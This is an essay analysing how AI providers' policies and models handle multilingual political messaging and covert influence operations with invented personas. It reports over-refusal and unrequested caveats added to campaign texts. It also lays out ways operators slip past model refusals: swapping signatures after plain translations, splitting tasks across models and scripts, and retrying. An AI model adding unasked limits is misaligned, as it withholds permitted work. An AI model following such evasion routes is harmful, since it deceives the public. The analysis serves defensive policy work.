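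The drama is in many languages, is closely adapted to each culture and has a different resident for each country. If it is about a tax reform or an election, it is also political. But its producers normally want listeners to know about the drama, so they have no reason to hide what connects the six versions. Audiences can enjoy an obvious pretence, and *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) gives the example of satirical accounts that post as God or Darth Vader. The decision would change if the producers opened a profile for the Polish character and used it to complain about the reform to people who had never heard of the drama.

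Web designers use invented testimonials to see how a page will look. For a site against the grain quota, a designer might ask for two sentences from "Marta, 41, Lublin" and a German equivalent. The placeholder "First name, age, town" would test the layout just as well, so a request for convincing names and life stories is slightly suspicious. The bigger risk is that somebody forgets to replace the testimonials, which would then mislead visitors even though the designer never meant them to. The deciding fact is therefore what appears on the site when it opens.

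Exiles may ask a model to remove regional expressions from their articles so that the secret police can't recognise them. Their request has the highest-ranked feature, hiding the origin of a text, but they have an excellent reason for it. If each exile signs with one pseudonym, readers are still right about how many witnesses there are, whereas someone ordering version B wants to pass off one author as five witnesses.

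Exile groups can run influence operations too. Anthropic linked one to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement abroad. The users generated faces that looked like average Iranians, gave them Persian voices and hid that they were artificial. Iranian dissidents have good reason to fear for their safety, but these faces didn't protect anyone because they didn't stand in for real witnesses.

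A charity might order fifty versions of a template letter in the first person, with blanks for the member's name, town and reasons. The blanks are a good sign because they let real members add their own details. A list of fifty ready-made names would be harder to explain unless the charity could show that those members had agreed to receive drafts. Their consent would show that the speakers weren't invented, but readers still might not know who was behind the letters. In the UAE case, even if both people had agreed with every word of their testimony, the UN audience would still have needed to know who wrote it and why.

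Research or teaching material can closely resemble material from a real influence operation. Williams and colleagues asked models for 15 variations of posts by an imaginary resident complaining, falsely, that the date of a local election had changed. A real operation could have used the same request, but the researchers showed the posts to volunteers to judge whether a person or an AI model had written them. They also note that much of the material in their larger set of requests looked "anodyne at face value", so strange wording wouldn't have exposed a real operation. A teacher can ask for notes in each example that point out the warning signs, which makes the posts more useful for students and less convenient to publish, although someone could delete the notes.

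The client who asks only for plain translations is the hardest to identify. In version B, that client could have the alliance's signed appeal translated into four languages, then use a text editor to replace the alliance's signature with those of the invented baker, farmer and others. The request would be identical to one for version A, so it would be reasonable for a model to translate the appeal on the evidence it had.

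Real operations have used translation in a similar way. Like Doppelganger, the Iranian operation International Union of Virtual Media used OpenAI's models to translate articles, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) described an operation that translated long articles critical of the United States into Spanish. The articles appeared on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. A reader would need to know who had paid for them, but a request for a Spanish translation wouldn't normally include that.

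The operators who promoted the supposed Burke Institute used ChatGPT for isolated posts. A request for one of those posts wouldn't have revealed the misattributed articles on the institute's website. OpenAI discovered those articles by investigating where the posts led.

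## What do the rules say, and how should an AI model and its provider respond?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both forbid version B of the grain appeal. Anthropic allows version A, but OpenAI might not. A model that receives a request like the alliance's can usually do most of the work. It can translate and adapt the text, ask who will sign anything that seems to be written in a private person's voice, and refuse only to write as residents whom the public would wrongly take for real people. If nothing in the request reveals a deception, the provider is better placed than the model to find one.

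### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic released its current rules on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. A new section on deceptive campaigns has separate rules for false speakers, hidden sponsors and hidden coordination. Users may not create fake personas, outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people hold a view. They may not conceal who sponsors a message intended to influence the public or officials. They also may not spread content through supposedly independent accounts or websites to hide its common source.

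Version B breaks all three rules, but breaking one is enough. The sponsorship rule also covers cyborg propaganda and campaigns like Monsanto's, whose supporters are real people.

Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which protects the radio drama in six languages. The exemption doesn't mention pseudonyms. The nurse who signs as "Olga" is a real witness, so she probably doesn't count as a fake persona, but she does mislead readers about her name. Anthropic could add a sentence to the policy to make clear to exiles whether they may use pseudonyms.

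The earlier rules already forbade most of this. As Search Engine Journal explains, the rules on fake accounts and news sites were scattered across several sections, and the new one covers commercial deception as well as political. Users now also may not seed the sources that search engines and AI answers draw on with content that misrepresents its origin. The September 2025 text did not mention search engines or AI answers. Suppose five fake local newspapers each report that bakers fear the quota. A chatbot that finds all five might tell its user that several independent sources agree, and the user would never see the websites, which might have looked suspicious.

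Anthropic also dropped automatic publishing from its list of high-risk uses, which require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. This makes automatic publishing easier for honest publishers. The French agency's automated newsrooms would now break the rules because of their false sources, and no longer for lack of qualified review.

OpenAI published the latest revision of its usage rules on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. The changelog lists no change to the political rules. One rule bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which covers version B. Another bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. The campaigning and lobbying bans apply even to a client who hides nothing.

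OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. It bans campaigning, including campaign emails, posts and versions written for particular groups of voters, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. It also bans fake testimonials, voter letters and comments. Version A is about a grain quota, not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, so it isn't campaigning in this sense. But it asks readers to write to their member of the European Parliament before a vote, which many people would call lobbying, a term the article doesn't define.

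| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, signed by the alliance | Allowed | Unclear, because it may count as lobbying |
| Openly signed campaign emails for a party standing in 15 countries | Allowed | Banned |
| A speech that a real candidate will give | Allowed | Allowed |
| A real farmers' group that hides its corporate sponsor | Banned | Probably banned as deceit |
| Version B | Banned | Banned |

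OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The restriction is also easier to enforce in one respect, because a reviewer can see that an account has produced 500 party emails without checking whether a claimed local speaker, such as a baker, is real. But it takes a useful tool away from a party like Volt, which campaigns openly, while a covert operator can get around it by describing the same work as journalism.

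Anthropic has moved away from that approach. Its June 2024 policy banned lobbying and advocacy for any political "issue or position", so it would have ruled out even version A. Anthropic relaxed this in 2025, explaining that the blanket ban had also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2026 revision removed a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), that ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or telling voters how to correct a mistake on their ballot. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that deceptive targeting is still prohibited.

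For multilingual campaigns, this is the better place to draw the line, because it separates Volt from the Social Design Agency.

Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case. Neither policy lists covert influence work among the uses that can never be exempted. This gap matters because the US military has run a covert campaign against Chinese vaccines, though neither policy indicates that anyone has received an exception for such work.

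### Google, Meta and the law

Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bans impersonating a real individual to deceive. It also bans deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content. The second rule fits version B better than the first does, because Sabine K. is not a real person. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also treats attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results as spam, and can rank the responsible sites lower or remove them. Anthropic, by contrast, can only act against people who use Claude.

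Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour targets networks that rely on fake accounts to mislead people about who is behind them, whether or not their posts are true. Meta could therefore remove the five residents' accounts without deciding how the quota would affect bread prices, but it would first have to discover that the accounts were connected.

Three laws might apply to version B, but none clearly covers an unpaid post by an invented person. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so it could apply to the grain appeal. It requires political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor, but its main duties fall on firms that sell advertising services and on the clients who buy them. If the alliance paid an agency to write and place the posts, the agency would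 probably have to identify the alliance. If the alliance's own staff opened a free account for Sabine K., the platform would have sold nothing and would probably not have to label the posts.

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. If an alliance employee checked the baker's lines before posting them, that might be enough for the exemption. Even with the disclosure, readers would learn only that AI had written the post, and could still believe that a real baker in Kassel had asked for it.

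The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, addresses invented speakers most directly, because it bans testimonials by people who don't exist. But it covers only products, services and businesses, so it would apply to an invented customer who praises an alliance member's flour but not to an invented baker who attacks a quota.

So an unpaid post by Sabine K. would break the rules of both the AI provider and the platform, but it might not break any of these three laws. That leaves much of the policing of such posts to private companies, which can change their rules whenever they like.

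### From translation to refusal

An order for version A needs no investigation. The model should convert the prices, replace the rye loaf and make the Polish text as persuasive as the German one, but leave the argument as it is. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) covers an update Anthropic published on 14 October and describes outside reviews by The Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project. The reviews found that Claude rarely refused political requests but sometimes added unrequested warnings or opposing arguments, for instance in an email written to support a cause.

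That habit does more damage in a translation than in an original text, because a client who reads no Romanian could publish an appeal that concedes half the case to the other side and not find out until a reader points it out. If the model notices an error, such as the wrong date for the vote, it should tell the client in the conversation and not make unexpected changes to the published text.

Suppose the client asks for the same message from "a baker in Kassel" without further explanation. The model can ask whether a real person will read and approve the text before it appears under her name. An honest client can answer in one line that Anna is a member and will see the draft tonight. A playwright can explain just as quickly that the baker is a character. The model doesn't need Anna's surname, and it shouldn't ask an exile for hers. It needs to know whether the speaker exists, which a dissident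 can confirm without putting a real name in a chat log.

It is worth asking whether Anna exists, even though a dishonest client can lie. Answering takes honest clients little effort, and some clients who invent a persona, such as marketing staff used to audience personas, may not have thought of the idea as deceptive. A false answer also gives the provider something to compare with the published posts if it later reviews the account.

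In an automated system, there may be nobody to answer the model's question. The model can then write the text with a blank for "the member who approves this statement" and explain why it left one. The question makes sense when the text is political, looks ready to publish and depends on somebody's personal experience. The model shouldn't ask it about every first-person text, because that would needlessly interrupt people such as novelists.

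If the client replies that the residents were invented to make the appeal more relatable, the model can offer other ways to do that. The alliance could sign a text that reads, "In a bakery that sells 500 loaves a day, customers would pay 100 euros more every day." This keeps the bakery and the 20 cents a loaf, and readers can see that the alliance did the calculation. The model could also draft interview questions for real bakers, or keep Sabine as an openly fictional character with the alliance's name beneath her story.

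Each published text has to carry the fiction label in its own language. Telling the model that "this is only fiction" doesn't inform readers in Kassel, and an English note at the bottom of a website doesn't inform Polish readers if the Polish post circulates without it.

Some clients will turn these offers down. If the client wants readers to believe the residents are real, or asks for five texts that nobody will connect, the model should decline to write the texts. It should also decline supporting work, such as writing the residents' life stories, planning a posting schedule that makes them look independent, or rewording the texts to hide their common source. It can still translate the appeal under the alliance's name, unless the client has already said that the name will come off afterwards, because then even a plain translation would help carry out the deception.

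A narrow refusal works best when the model states it openly, for example by saying, "I can't write these as real residents, but I can write them as statements from the alliance." The model doesn't need to accuse the client of working for a foreign government. Deliberately writing a bad Polish text would be worse than refusing, because an innocent client couldn't tell that anything was wrong and so couldn't correct the misunderstanding. If the client then asks for "just a first-person text, without a name", the model should consider that request in light of what it learned earlier in the conversation.

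The provider is responsible for reviewing the account. Good reasons to start a review would include a demand to hide the common source, a tip from another company, or a series of similar requests after a refusal. A reviewer can then look for the published texts and the names on them, and check whether related accounts requested the versions in other languages. Anthropic also bans coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection, so dividing version B among five accounts would not get around its rules.

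Anthropic can warn users, limit their use or close their accounts. It also says that a blocked response does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. That is the right way to treat a single declined request, especially if the client then accepted the version with the alliance's signature. OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions, which matters most for those whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

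### Should the model judge, or only the provider?

A provider could tell its models to write almost anything that isn't plainly harmful and leave influence operations to its investigators. The main argument for this is that the investigators have better evidence. Data Center Bandwagon's complaints about electricity bills looked ordinary one at a time, and a model that refused every such complaint would mostly have refused Americans with high bills. OpenAI could ban the accounts because it looked at their activity as a whole.

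Account review is slow, however, and only reaches accounts that a program or a person has flagged. Someone could open an account in the morning, request the five invented residents' messages, and publish them by evening. Review can also mean that staff read private conversations, which is serious for an exile group even if they find nothing wrong. A provider that reviewed every political translation would scare away some of the people it most ought to serve.

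Some requests also need no further evidence. If a client writes that the baker doesn't exist and that readers must not find out, the deception is already clear without the account's history. Writing the text anyway and relying on an investigator to catch it later would be a poor way to apply a rule against fake personas.

The best objection to refusing at this point is that it teaches operators what to leave out, as happened with the Malaysian election platform. But an operator who hides from the model that the five voices must seem unrelated has to check for repeated phrases and shared examples without its help. A skilled team will do that easily, so the benefit of refusing is modest.

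It makes sense for the model to act on what the client has told it and for the provider to act on patterns across requests. The model shouldn't try to infer a network of accounts from one Polish paragraph. The provider shouldn't rely on the model's refusals alone, because a client who writes nothing suspicious will never trigger one.

This division may shift as AI models do more of the work themselves. A model that only translates a paragraph has very little information about the campaign. If it also plans the campaign, opens the accounts and posts the texts, it has nearly all the information an investigator would want. In 2026, before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether models could run an influence operation from beginning to end without a person prompting each step. The latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards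 were in place. Without the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

The refusals are encouraging, but an operator could split up the work. One model could write the texts, another could manage a list of accounts, and an ordinary script could do the posting. Each model would then have about as little information about the operation as the translator who received Doppelganger's article about the Middle East.

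### What tests and real refusals can show

In Anthropic's simulated influence operations, as mentioned earlier, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Those rates sound high, but an operator can start again after a refusal. Suppose that the figure for Opus applies to whole conversations and that each new attempt has the same 6% chance of getting an inappropriate response, regardless of the earlier attempts. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

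1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 0.46

So the operator would succeed about 46% of the time with Opus and about 65% with Sonnet. These figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a plan once will often refuse it again, which would lower the figures, while an operator who learns from each refusal would raise them. The calculation still shows why a provider should look at repeated attempts. A model in a new conversation may have no record of the previous nine, but the account's history contains them all.

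The test measured the models without the monitoring and system prompt that Anthropic adds when they are in use. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The reported results also don't include a matching set of innocent conversations of the same length, such as a charity gradually developing a drama with six local casts. Without that comparison, a model could score well on the simulated operations by becoming suspicious of everyone who asks for a second character.

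Financial Express reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the McCain Institute have also tested the safeguards of Claude models released since then. The tests covered the United States, Israel and Brazil, which all have national elections in 2026. Financial Express gives no scores, so the tests don't yet show whether the newer models improve on April's 94% in long conversations.

There is less evidence from real refusals. The best-documented one is ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, which apparently went ahead anyway. Almost nobody reacted to the posts OpenAI found, but the refusal probably wasn't the reason. Several operations that did get text from ChatGPT reached equally few people, and the operators it refused had other models to use.

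The status report that the user later brought to ChatGPT claimed that the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for support, which hardly requires a language model. The refusal kept OpenAI's model out of the planning, which has some value even if it didn't prevent any of the memes attacking Takaichi. A refusal might achieve more with a small client. An alliance with one communications officer, no fake accounts and a Friday deadline may well accept the signed version instead.

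The case also shows how the two kinds of judgement can work together. If OpenAI had closed the account immediately after the refusal, it might never have seen the status report or known which hashtags to search for. But OpenAI mentions a refusal only for the plan, not for the status reports, which described the same sort of work. Polishing an internal report helps an organisation that invents fake residents, even though it doesn't put them in front of the public.

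Waiting for evidence is defensible while an operation gets little help from the model and few people see its posts, but it would be much harder to defend if the operation were using the model to produce a thousand usable comments a day.

### Who pays for a wrong refusal?

Financial Express reports that Anthropic analysed 250,000 randomly chosen conversations that people in the United States had with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% of them (roughly 1,275) concerned elections and voting, and about 0.002% (roughly five) contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

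If a model wrongly refused 1% of the honest election conversations, it would turn away about 13 people. Even if it caught all five violators, most of the people it refused would be innocent. With only five cases, the true share of violations could easily be half or twice the measured share. Anthropic could count only the violations it recognised, so a client who ordered plain translations and changed the signatures afterwards would have been counted as honest. The sample also covers only one country, where probably few people asked for a political text in five languages.

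A refusal would hurt some of the 13 more than others. Amnesty could give the text to one of its own translators. The Open Grain Alliance could hire an agency at its members' expense. A group of exiles may have only two people who write the language well, both with other jobs, and may have turned to a model because it couldn't afford a translator. A small party refused three days before the vote would probably have no Polish leaflet.

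These groups may also be the most likely to look suspicious. Exiles ask to hide their origins and use pseudonyms. A volunteer group may have no website for a reviewer to check, and a diaspora organisation may write its instructions in one language, ask for text in another and connect from a third country. An operator in Moscow would show many of the same signs. A large, well-known charity or a company with a public relations firm can more easily prove that it exists.

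Language could make the difference larger. A model that has learned from less text in Uyghur or Dagbani may misread an idiom as a threat, or fail to recognise the phrase that marks a story as fiction. It may also miss a real demand to deceive. Anthropic's published election results are not broken down by language, so we can't tell from them whether a Uyghur speaker gets more or fewer wrong refusals than an English speaker.

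A direct test would give the model the same legitimate and harmful requests in each language, with native speakers checking that the translations sound like real requests. It would report wrong refusals and wrong compliance separately, because an overall score could hide that a model refuses too much in one language and too little in another. It should also count unrequested caveats, which a tally of refusals would miss.

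The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests in English and 3% in Uyghur. With 300 legitimate requests per language (Anthropic used 300 in total), the expected result is three refusals in English and nine in Uyghur. Chance alone could produce a gap that size often enough to make the result inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the test would need nearly 800 legitimate requests per language.

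Until somebody publishes such results, the safest policy for less-served languages is to rely more on asking who will sign the message and less on refusing. If the model misunderstands a Dagbani speaker, she can correct it by answering the question. If it refuses outright, she may leave, and the provider will mistakenly record that it declined a harmful request.
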